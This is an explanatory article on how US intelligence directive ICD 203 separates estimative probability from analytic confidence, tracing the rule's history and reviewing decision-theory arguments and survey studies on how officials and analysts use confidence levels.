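# Analytic confidence and probability in intelligence judgments under ICD 203

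## What does ICD 203 require analysts to say about probability and confidence?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), "Analytic Standards", is the set of rules that analysis from US intelligence agencies must follow. The Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees those agencies, first issued it in 2007 and replaced it with a revised version in 2015. Part of it concerns uncertainty. Analysts rarely know that a judgment is right, and the directive separates two things they can tell a reader about that: how likely the judgment is to be true, and how good the grounds for it are. An invented judgment in the approved form might run:

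> The Ruritanian navy will probably commission a second submarine before the end of the year. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because a shipyard engineer with a good reporting record described successful sea trials, but no other source corroborates the account, and our latest satellite images of the yard are four months old.

"Probably" gives the estimative probability, or likelihood, which is the analyst's estimate of the chance that a statement is true or an event will happen. "Moderate confidence" reports analytic confidence, which is how sound the analyst believes the basis for the judgment is. The label (high, moderate or low) is called the confidence level. The reasons after the colon, about the engineer, the missing second source and the old pictures, explain why the analyst has only moderate confidence in the judgment.

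### The 2015 rules

The current text of ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The second of its nine "tradecraft standards" deals with uncertainty. For each major judgment, analysts should indicate and explain both the likelihood of the event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment. That confidence may draw on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic.

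Under the directive, analysts should also note the causes of uncertainty, such as the type, currency and amount of information, gaps in knowledge, and the nature of the issue. They should explain how the uncertainty affects the analysis, for instance how far a judgment depends on an assumption, and where appropriate they should name indicators that would make them more or less certain. In a fuller version of the submarine judgment, the analysts would state their assumption that the yard's workers will not strike, and add that the arrival of a second trained crew at the naval base would make them more certain.

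Most of this is guidance, worded with "should". The vocabulary of probability is a "must". Analysts who express a likelihood have to take their terms from this scale:

| Probability | One set of words | The other set of words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
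| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms. If they mix the two sets, they must add a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability. The bands are symmetrical around 50 percent but vary greatly in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, while "almost certain" covers four. Neighbouring bands share their edges, so an estimate of exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". No term covers 0 or 100 percent.

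The directive is less clear about whether an analyst may write "70 percent" instead of a verbal term. It calls for "one of the following sets of terms" and then prints three rows, two of words and one of percentages, without stating whether the percentages count as a set. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, described the draft revision as including an option to use numbers. The final wording is compatible with that option but does not state it explicitly.

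The directive's other "must" is that a product may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The only reason it gives is "to avoid confusion". The rule prohibits "We have high confidence that the navy will probably commission a second submarine", because a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean that the event is more likely than "probably" suggests. The rule does not apply to "We assess with high confidence that the navy has a second submarine", which contains no likelihood term and so leaves the reader without a probability.

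ICD 203 does not require analysts to state a confidence level. Its ban on combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence applies only to products that use confidence levels, and an analyst can meet the standard by describing the evidence and its gaps in ordinary prose. The directive assigns "very likely" a range 15 percentage points wide, but it does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so writers decide what those terms mean.

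### Who defines high, moderate and low

The definitions come from further down. The best known belong to the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the body that prepares National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which are formal written judgments issued on behalf of the US intelligence agencies together. Since 2005 the NIC has printed a textbox headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its estimates. In the version that Marchio reproduces, the levels work roughly as follows:

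- **High:** the judgment rests on high-quality information, or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible, or both. The textbox adds that such a judgment is still not a fact and may be wrong.
- **Moderate:** the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but its quality or corroboration falls short of what a higher level would need.
- **Low:** the information is questionable, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support solid inferences, or the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

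In June 2013 guidance to the agencies, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, defined analytic confidence more narrowly as the degree of conviction in a judgment, primarily reflecting how much the analyst trusts the sources. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 summarises that guidance.

The two definitions agree on most cases, including the submarine. They can differ when the question is easy and the sources are thin. Suppose an analyst judges that a government with a two-thirds majority will pass its budget, based only on newspapers and long familiarity with the country. Under the NIC's wording, the nature of the issue is enough to justify high confidence. Under Cardillo's, the analyst would have to consider how far to trust the newspapers, and might well express only moderate confidence. The NIC also mentions the nature of the issue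 only under "high", so its textbox doesn't cover the reverse case, in which the sources are excellent but the question is very hard.

Individual agencies wrote their own criteria. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most organisations accepted the NIC's three levels but disagreed about how to assign them. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sourcing. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception. Two agencies could therefore assign different levels to the same shipyard engineer's report if only one of them considers the chance that the navy planted the story. A reader who sees only the word "moderate" cannot tell which criteria the agency used. The scholars Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser have since distinguished three things that a statement of confidence can convey.

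ICD 203 also does not restrict which confidence levels may go with which probabilities. The university paper treats "probably" with moderate confidence as a plausible pair and "almost certainly" with low confidence as nonsense, because an analyst with a poor basis for a judgment should not be almost certain of it. Both pairs comply with the directive if the analyst states the probability and the confidence level in separate sentences.

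### How the rules came about

The directive's rules on probability descend from the work of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued for using a few expressions of odds consistently. The essay opens with a briefing officer who points to a map and says that there is an airfield at a certain location, that it is "almost certainly" a military one, and that the country "possibly" will build it up into a strategic base. The first statement is close to plain fact, the second is a judgment with a fairly definite probability, and the third could mean nearly anything.

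Kent's remedy was a table that assigned percentages to phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. The other terms were "chances about even", "probably not" and "almost certainly not". The 2015 scale is similar, but some of the numbers differ. A 90 percent chance was "almost certain" for Kent and is only "very likely" under ICD 203. Kent's ranges also left small gaps, between 12 and 20 percent and between 60 and 63 percent, which the ICD 203 ranges cover.

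The essay does not discuss confidence, as the National Intelligence University paper points out. When analysts of that period wrote about confidence, they usually meant the margin of error around a number. For instance, a 1953 memorandum on Soviet economic statistics proposed restating each estimate to reflect the relative degree of confidence in it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was the first to try both scales together, after pressure from its customers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and Anthony Cordesman, a member of his staff, complained repeatedly that analysts hid the limitations of their estimates in footnotes and failed to quantify uncertainty. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. In January 1976, as Marchio recounts, DIA began printing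 two marks in the text of selected products, a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low).

At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers of one of its product lines, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages and believed that these increased their confidence in the information. Respondents showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July, DIA extended percentages to all major judgments in that product line and dropped the letters.

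This early result points against stating confidence separately, but only 17 percent of the readers answered, and those who did may have been the ones who cared most about numbers. The letter grades covered only the sources, while analytic confidence in the present sense also includes the analyst's reasoning, assumptions and grasp of the subject.

The percentages continued at least until August 1977 and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio attributes their end largely to the departure of the people who had wanted them, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Some participating analysts had also warned that a percentage could make an analyst's hunch seem more precise than it was.

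For the next quarter century, the agencies used confidence terms loosely. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that, despite its name, matched likelihood expressions to ranges of probability. By the early 2000s, NIEs increasingly included explicit confidence levels for their judgments, but without definitions or criteria.

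The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, did not explain whether "high confidence" meant that analysts thought a claim very probable, thought the evidence for it very good, or both. Better definitions might have obliged analysts to state how good the evidence was, though they would not have improved it. The presidential commission that examined the failure reported in March 2005 that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgments or the assumptions behind them.

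The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the agencies to evaluate whether their products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The word "or" left open whether uncertainty and confidence were separate concepts. The NIC's textbox followed in 2005, and the first ICD 203 made the law's standard a rule on 21 June 2007.

That version emphasized confidence much more than the present one does. The National Intelligence University paper quotes it as requiring products to indicate "the level of confidence in analytic judgments", explain the basis for it, and link sources of uncertainty to confidence levels "logically and consistently". The directive did not define the levels. ODNI staff drafted standards for assigning uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but these were never approved as policy for all the agencies. The agencies wrote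 their own notes instead, and analysts argued on internal blogs about whether confidence differed from likelihood at all. One analyst thought the agencies were trying to communicate "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

Cardillo's guidance of 13 June 2013 responded to senior officials who found the confidence statements in their intelligence confusing. It defined the two terms and required NIC products and material in the President's Daily Brief to present probabilities and their confidence levels in separate statements. Other offices could still choose whether to use confidence levels. Cardillo promised that a revised ICD 203 would make the separation standard for all the agencies.

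James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed that revision on 2 January 2015. It kept confidence separate from likelihood and added a scale of fixed probability terms with numerical ranges, which Marchio describes as an adaptation of Kent's table. Analysts had been required to supply confidence levels in 2007, but the revision made them optional, provided that analysts did not combine them with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The promised clarity about confidence was still missing in 2018, when the NIC, DIA and the Department of Energy were among those issuing new or revised notes on the subject. In 2019 the university paper invited readers to consider replacing confidence levels altogether.

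### Amendments since 2015

ODNI has amended the directive twice since then. Neither amendment concerns probability or confidence, and the rules on uncertainty still match those in the original 2015 version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* word for word. One amendment made the ODNI analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about bias or politicisation, an independent post and the head of a network of such officials across the agencies. Its printed date of 21 January 2022 must be wrong, because it cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The other amendment requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. It probably carries out a law of 23 December 2022 on that subject, which CustomsMobile reprints in its notes to the US Code. ODNI dates the latest approval of the standards to June 2023.

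There is no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 ODNI still listed ICD 203 among its directives, under a notice that intelligence policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction", and in August its public account of the standards listed no approval after June 2023. The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* shows 2025 amendments to other directives but none to ICD 203. That is weak evidence by itself, since the list also omits the two amendments ODNI did make. The review could still change the rules, but as of mid-2026 analysts were working under the wording Clapper signed.

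## What does a confidence level add to a probability?

Someone asked for the chance that an unfamiliar coin will land heads will probably say 50 percent. After watching 1,000 tosses, about half of them heads, the same person will still say 50 percent, but with much better grounds. The decision theorists Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill use these two cases in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017) to show that a probability doesn't indicate how strong the grounds for it are.

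A probability alone leaves out second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability estimate to give. Suppose an analyst has 100 units of belief to spread over the possible estimates, from 0 to 100 percent. For the unseen coin, the units might be spread evenly along the whole scale. After 1,000 tosses, nearly all of them lie between 45 and 55 percent. The analyst reports the average, which is 50 percent in both cases, so a reader who sees only that figure can't tell the two spreads apart. A group of coin experts would also average 50 percent if half were sure of heads and half were sure of tails.

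### Three dimensions of confidence

A confidence level reduces this spread to one word. Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard think one word is not enough. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), their paper, divides confidence into three attributes that can vary independently and that matter for different decisions.

The reliability of the available evidence is how far a judgment rests on evidence about the case rather than on prior assumptions. Knowing only that a disease is rare, a doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have it. Another doctor can reach the same conclusion after a long series of tests. The probabilities may match, but only the second doctor has learned much about this patient. Agencies often count sources, but the number is at best a proxy for reliability, since one decisive source can be enough.

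Friedman and Zeckhauser would measure reliability by comparing the analyst's second-order uncertainty with what it would have been had she started by giving every possible estimate equal credibility. If the two are close, her starting assumptions no longer matter much. However, the measure would wrongly give a perfect score to an analyst who did start that way and has since learned nothing. Reliability matters mainly to whether a decision-maker can justify an action that harms someone. Courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason, because a juror can become convinced of a defendant's guilt without good evidence.

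The range of reasonable opinion is how widely well-informed people could differ about the right probability. The width of the second-order spread, for instance its standard deviation, measures this range. Good evidence often narrows the range, but not always. Climate scientists work from detailed simulations that leave little room for personal assumptions, yet teams with different models still reach substantially different results. Conversely, people who share a strong assumption may agree closely despite having hardly any evidence. A wide range makes a decision harder to defend as legitimate, which is one reason most US criminal juries must be unanimous. It also gives a decision-maker a reason to ask advisers why they disagree.

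Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with more work in the time available. High responsiveness means low confidence. Analysts can measure responsiveness by the range of values the estimate might later take, which depends on how much time and money the decision-maker will spend. For example, the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative, and experts differ widely on it, so any estimate deserves low confidence by the first two standards. But another month of study would probably change the estimate little, so a president who must decide this month would gain little by asking for it.

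Friedman and Zeckhauser offer these measures to show that the ideas are distinct and coherent. They do not claim that analysts should put numbers on them in everyday reports.

### What waiting is worth

Responsiveness has the clearest effect on a decision. Suppose, for example, that acting on a claim gains 40 if the claim is true and loses 60 if it is false, while doing nothing yields 0. If the claim's probability is *p*, the expected value of acting is 40*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 60. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing only when *p* is above 60 percent. At 50 percent, its expected value is −10, so the decision-maker waits.

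The decision-maker might also have access to a free inquiry that is equally likely to move the estimate to 10 percent or to 90 percent. At 10 percent the decision-maker would do nothing and get 0. At 90 percent acting would be worth 30. The average is 15, so the inquiry is worth 15. An inquiry that would leave the estimate at 50 percent, or could only move it to 45 or 55 percent, is worth nothing because it would not change the decision.

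A wide range of opinion does not by itself make further inquiry worthwhile. If one group of experts put the probability at 10 percent and another at 90, but no obtainable evidence could settle their dispute, the estimate would stay at 50 percent and there would be no point in waiting.

Waiting can also be risky. Suppose the estimate is 70 percent, which makes acting now worth 10, and an inquiry would move it to 50 or 90 percent with equal chance. The decision-maker would then act only at 90 percent, for an average of 15, which is 5 better than acting now. If the target is likely enough to escape during the inquiry, the expected loss from waiting will exceed 5 and the decision-maker should act now.

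President Barack Obama faced a similar problem in the autumn of 2010, when intelligence officials told him that the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for other ways to collect information. Some of these helped, but none conclusively identified the people inside. By the spring of 2011, the officials had run out of feasible methods, and waiting longer made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave, so Obama ordered the raid.

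His advisers still disagreed about the probability. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put it at 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. With the invented payoffs above, a raid would be worth 35 on the first estimate and zero on the second. Averaging the two estimates would have hidden the reason for the gap. When Obama asked about it, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

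Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty to change between autumn and spring, and that the change was decisive. The chronology fits, but "decisive" is a strong word for a conclusion that relies heavily on Morell's memoir. By their own account, the disadvantages of delay were also growing, and that alone could have pushed Obama towards acting.

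### Four claims about one building

The other main case is harder to read, because people often run several judgments together. In 2007 US intelligence concluded that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Israel bombed the site on 6 September of that year. Officials later explained the American assessment to reporters, in the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had given President George W. Bush four judgments, each with its own confidence level:

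| Judgment | Confidence level at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea are cooperating on nuclear activities | High |
| They are cooperating on the construction of this reactor | Medium (higher after the strike) |
| The reactor's purpose is to produce fuel for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The analysts had dozens of photographs taken at the site, some inside the building, and had matched its windows, doors and ducts to overhead images. The CIA also tested the conclusion with a red team, a group assigned to argue against the working view. According to Micah Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the best alternative explanation the team could find was a fake reactor.

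The case for a weapons programme was mostly deduction. The building had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, and officials could think of no reason other than weapons for Syria to take such a risk. They had not found a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, or any work on a warhead. "We believe it," one official told the reporters, adding that confidence was low "based on the physical evidence". A colleague insisted that the levels distinguished judgments with a large body of evidence from those without one, and did not mean "more or less sure".

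Michael Hayden, CIA director at the time, described the assessment in the same way in a Bangor Daily News column, *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011). He wrote that he had told Bush that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, and that he had labelled the finding "low confidence" only because the other parts of a programme were missing. He was answering the journalist Bob Woodward, who had written that Hayden stressed the point "to underscore his uncertainty" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

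On the question of weapons, the evidence was thin but officials' opinions seem to have differed little, and "low confidence" described only the evidence. On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) gave the same conclusion without a confidence level, stating that there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

Friedman and Zeckhauser do not always distinguish the four judgments. They write that analysts had no reliable evidence that al-Kibar was a military facility, and later that the evidence on al-Kibar was more reliable than the evidence on Abbottabad. Both statements can be true if the first concerns the reactor's purpose and the second concerns its existence.

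The low confidence level affected the decision. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". But Bush might have declined to attack even if the agencies had had high confidence. Zenko reports that his primary concern was the risk to American interests from another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country.

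Friedman and Zeckhauser add that Bush had time to wait, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from yielding weapons-grade material. The officials at the briefing thought it could start operating at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely first. The two estimates are compatible, because a reactor has to run for some time before anyone can extract plutonium from its fuel. But bombing a running reactor risks spreading radioactive material, so a strike probably had to come before start-up, and waiting was riskier than Friedman and Zeckhauser allow.

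New evidence has since strengthened some of the judgments more than others. After the Assad government fell, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained access to Syrian sites and reported that the government had hidden a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, which largely answers a question that officials would not answer at the 2008 briefing about where the fuel would come from. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the design was very efficient for producing weapons material but that "intentions cannot be judged", according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The reactor's existence is now beyond reasonable dispute,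 but its purpose remains an inference, though a better supported one than in 2007.

### Does confidence matter if the choice is immediate?

Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a confidence level adds nothing to the probability when choosing an action. A decision-maker should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose that in the earlier gamble the right estimate is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. Acting is worth −50 at 10 percent and 30 at 90 percent, which averages to −10, the same as when the analyst is sure that the right estimate is 50 percent. The payoff rises in a straight line with the probability, so only the average estimate affects the result, not the spread around it.

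Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this. They note that many people prefer a known 50 percent chance to an unknown one, and that most decision theorists regard this preference as a mistake. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises policymakers without firm probabilities to stick to expected value anyway and "do your best with probabilities and values".

The argument from delay is consistent with this. It uses the same theory but adds the option of finding out more before choosing. Real decision-makers often have that option, and they can't work out its value from a probability alone. The argument no longer applies once they have to choose immediately.

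Many people also object on ethical grounds to a government harming anyone without concrete justification, however sure its officials feel. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of racial profiling by police, which is disputed largely because it burdens people without reliable signs of their personal guilt. A defender of expected utility could answer that officials should lower the probability, since certainty without evidence is usually misplaced. This is a good answer in many cases, but officials also need to persuade other people. Someone who does not share an official's assumptions can still examine a photograph of a reactor vessel, whereas "why else would they build it?" convinces only those who already hold a similar view of Syria. After Iraq, Bush needed a case that would survive such scrutiny.

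Bradley, Helgeson and Hill reject the premise that people should use the same probability for every decision. Their preferred model, which Hill developed in 2013, starts from a set of nested probability ranges. An analyst might have low confidence that the right estimate lies between 65 and 75 percent, moderate confidence that it lies between 55 and 85, and high confidence that it lies between 40 and 95. The analyst can be more confident in a wider range because it rules out less. The stakes of a decision determine how much confidence it requires, and so which range to use.

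Within that range the decision-maker can apply a cautious rule, such as choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad. When stakes are low, the decision-maker uses the narrow range, where acting in the gamble above is worth at least 5, and so acts. When stakes are high, the decision-maker uses the widest range, where acting could be worth −20, and so does not act. Expected utility alone cannot produce this switch, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, whether the gamble is a bus ride without a ticket or a nuclear plant near a town.

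The model suits intelligence work in one respect, because it needs only a ranking of confidence levels, which "high", "moderate" and "low" supply, whereas many rival models require a measure of how much more confident an analyst is in one estimate than in another. But someone still has to measure the stakes and decide how much caution they call for. Caution also may not favour inaction. In the gamble, doing nothing does no harm, but a president who leaves a weapons reactor standing may face the worst outcome.

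Critics also object to the underlying idea. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of a related proposal for climate assessments, argues that the proposal could make the communication of uncertainty unclear and potentially misleading. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They defend giving up precision for confidence and blame the opposition on "an overzealous Bayesianism", by which they roughly mean insisting on a single precise probability where the evidence cannot support one. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon, since it concerns what rational choice requires.

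### "Almost certainly", with low confidence

The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released argues that some combinations of probability and confidence make no sense, such as "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence. If the two were separate, any level of one should be compatible with any level of the other. The paper argues that the factors that matter for a probability matter equally for the confidence in it.

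Arithmetic supports part of the claim. When the average estimate is *m*, the standard deviation of the second-order uncertainty can't exceed the square root of *m*(1 − *m*), a limit it reaches when all the belief is at 0 and 100 percent. The limit is 50 percentage points for an average of 50 percent, but only about 17 points for an average of 97 percent, the middle of the "almost certain" band. An analyst who says "almost certainly" has therefore already ruled out a very wide spread of plausible estimates, at least in her own view.

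The same limit applies to responsiveness. An analyst at 97 percent cannot expect new information to lower her estimate on average. If she did, she should have lowered it already. The chance that new information will take it to 50 percent or below is at most 6 percent. In the gamble above, even a free inquiry that was certain to reveal the truth would be worth only 1.8 to her, compared with 20 to an analyst at 50 percent. An inquiry could still be worth buying if the stakes were large enough.

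No such limit applies to reliability. The doctor who rules out a rare disease without a test is nearly certain despite having almost no evidence about the patient. Hayden's judgment on Syria's weapons programme was similar. "Part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is," he recalled telling Bush, before adding that he could give that judgment only with low confidence. Bush used both pieces of information, the judgment and the confidence level.

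The university paper's example seems absurd partly because it forecasts an invasion. Invasions are rare on any given day, so only strong evidence about Sylvania could make one almost certain for tomorrow, and that evidence would justify more than low confidence. The opposite forecast doesn't seem odd, and its low confidence is a sensible warning: "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no sources in Sylvania and are relying on how seldom countries invade each other." This fits the National Intelligence Council's definition of low confidence, but it would still sound like a contradiction under Robert Cardillo's, which is based on conviction.

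## Do analysts and readers keep the two apart?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how readers respond to statements of confidence, but left out the ambiguous word "confidence" itself. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, which trains mid-career officers and officials. About a third were civilians, 12 percent were officers from other countries, and the response rate was 88 percent.

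Each respondent judged three proposals: a raid to free hostages who might not be in the building, a drone strike on a man who might be a civilian, and limits on air travel because of a terrorist plot that might be a hoax. Each description gave one of two probabilities 15 percentage points apart, such as 60 or 75 percent in the hostage case. The analysts in each description also had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, disagreed minimally or significantly, and did or did not believe that more investigation could substantially change their assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser assigned the versions at random.

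Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. The table shows Friedman and Zeckhauser's estimates of how much each change in the description moved the average rating.

| Change in the description | Approve the proposal | Gather more information first | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
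| More reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Less responsive to new information | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

Three of these effects could be due to chance: the effect of evidence on approval, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effects of responsiveness on the last two answers.

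The bottom row's pattern clearly differs from the first row's. If officials had simply treated low confidence as a lower probability, all the lower rows would show the first row's pattern with smaller effects. Responsiveness, in the bottom row, affected willingness to delay slightly more than 15 points of probability did, but it affected approval only a third as much and had almost no effect on the ethical question. The rows for evidence and disagreement look more like the first, so some respondents may have used those statements to adjust the probability in their own minds. The survey did not ask for their own estimates, which would have shown whether they did.

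Surprisingly, disagreement among analysts increased officials' support for delay mainly when further work was unlikely to change the assessment. In that case, average agreement with gathering more information was 5.01 if the analysts disagreed and 4.31 if they did not. When further work could change the assessment, the averages were 5.32 and 5.19, a difference that could be due to chance. Friedman and Zeckhauser read this as a sensible two-step rule, in which officials first ask whether delay will produce information and, if it won't, still hesitate while the analysts disagree. But waiting for evidence makes no sense if no obtainable evidence can settle the dispute. The officials may have doubted that disagreeing analysts could be so sure their assessment wouldn't change, or they may have wanted time to hear both sides.

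The main limit of the experiment is that respondents read descriptions of the dimensions in plain words, and none saw only a label such as "moderate confidence". The results show that officials can use this information when someone spells it out, but not whether they can infer it from a confidence level. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against treating the effect sizes as predictions about real decisions, which involve many other pressures.

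### People rating their own forecasts

In the second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser studied the people making the estimates. They recruited 1,000 respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each respondent gave probabilities for ten of twenty political questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the presidency. For each forecast, respondents then rated on a five-point scale whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether their own answer could change with more study.

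The paper dates this survey to 30 June 2017, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2016. The questions, which Friedman and Zeckhauser reproduce in full, refer to the 2016 election as still to come and to the British vote to leave the European Union, held on 23 June 2016, as past. Respondents also gave Clinton an average 64 percent chance of winning the election, which she had lost seven months before the printed date.

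Only 17 percent of forecasts received the same rating on all three dimensions, and for 25 percent the ratings were at least three points apart. The correlation was 0.27 between reliability and range of opinion, 0.34 between reliability and responsiveness, and 0.53 between range and responsiveness. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings always rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

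Part of that spread may come from the wording. Agreeing with the first statement counted as high confidence, while agreeing with the other two counted as low. Someone who tends to agree with survey statements would therefore score high on reliability and low on the others without distinguishing among the three. The averages fit this pattern, at 3.40 for reliability and 2.29 and 2.34 for the others.

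The differences between questions are better evidence, because a habit of agreeing would affect every question alike. Friedman and Zeckhauser adjusted each rating for the respondent's general tendencies, the other two ratings, and how far the probability was from 50 percent. About 65 percent of the remaining differences between questions were statistically significant. On Clinton's chances, for example, respondents reported unusually good evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for disagreement.

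They did not keep reliability and probability entirely separate, though. Other things equal, forecasts of 0 or 100 percent had reliability ratings about one point higher than forecasts of 50 percent. They may not have confused the two, since good evidence often pushes an estimate towards 0 or 100 percent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that professional analysts should do at least as well as untrained people. That is plausible as far as ability goes, but agency analysts have to fit everything into one of three labels, whereas the respondents had three separate scales.

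### What "confident" means in ordinary English

Readers also interpret the word in their own way. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) tested what listeners infer from "I am 70% sure" and "I think there is a 70% chance". They showed 128 students ten pairs of such statements, matched in percentage, and asked which speaker was more likely to have reasoned in a given way. In one pair, both speakers expected to win a poker tournament, and the students judged which was more likely to be thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players.

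Students tended to match "sure" with reasoning about the particular case, a feeling of knowing, or control over the outcome, and "chance" with frequencies and outside forces. The 105 students who always gave different speakers different reasons when offered two averaged 7.78 matches out of 10 in the predicted direction, where guessing would average 5. Ülkümen and her co-authors conclude that confidence language suggests uncertainty about something knowable, and likelihood language suggests randomness.

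Under ICD 203, "70% sure" and "70% chance" are both probabilities. Analytic confidence concerns the basis for a probability, regardless of whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. An analyst who has seen a coin tossed 1,000 times can have high confidence in a 50 percent estimate for heads without being confident that the next toss will be heads. A reader who takes "high confidence" in its everyday sense will think the analysts believe they know the answer.

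People also tie confidence to high probability in everyday speech. In another of the experiments by Ülkümen and colleagues, 154 students chose the more natural wording for a prediction and then filled in a percentage. They gave an average of 74.7 percent when they had chosen "sure" and 53.2 percent when they had chosen "chance". This only indirectly supports the directive's ban on putting confidence and likelihood in one sentence, because none of these experiments used "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

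### Fixed words and scored forecasts

People do not reliably interpret even words with official percentages as officially defined. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to give numbers for terms from the British scale, plus "roughly even chance" from the American one. The participants were not native English speakers and did not see the official ranges.

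The median answer for "likely" was 70 percent and for "almost certain" 95 percent, both close to the intended values. For "remote chance" the median was 30 percent, compared with a British midpoint of 2.5 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 65 percent. "Realistic possibility", a British term centred on 45 percent, had a median of 60 percent. Nobody could run the same test on "moderate confidence", because it has no official number to compare answers with.

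Analysts may not consult the scale much either. A former analyst who wrote or edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that a "tiny percentage" of them used the ICD 203 framework. The writer adds that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the scale, so the complaint is presumably that they use the words without thinking of the probability ranges. This is one person's recollection, from an opinion piece arguing for a simpler scale.

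Anyone can score probabilities against what happened, which is a major advantage. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 57 percent of the time. When a subset used words instead, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

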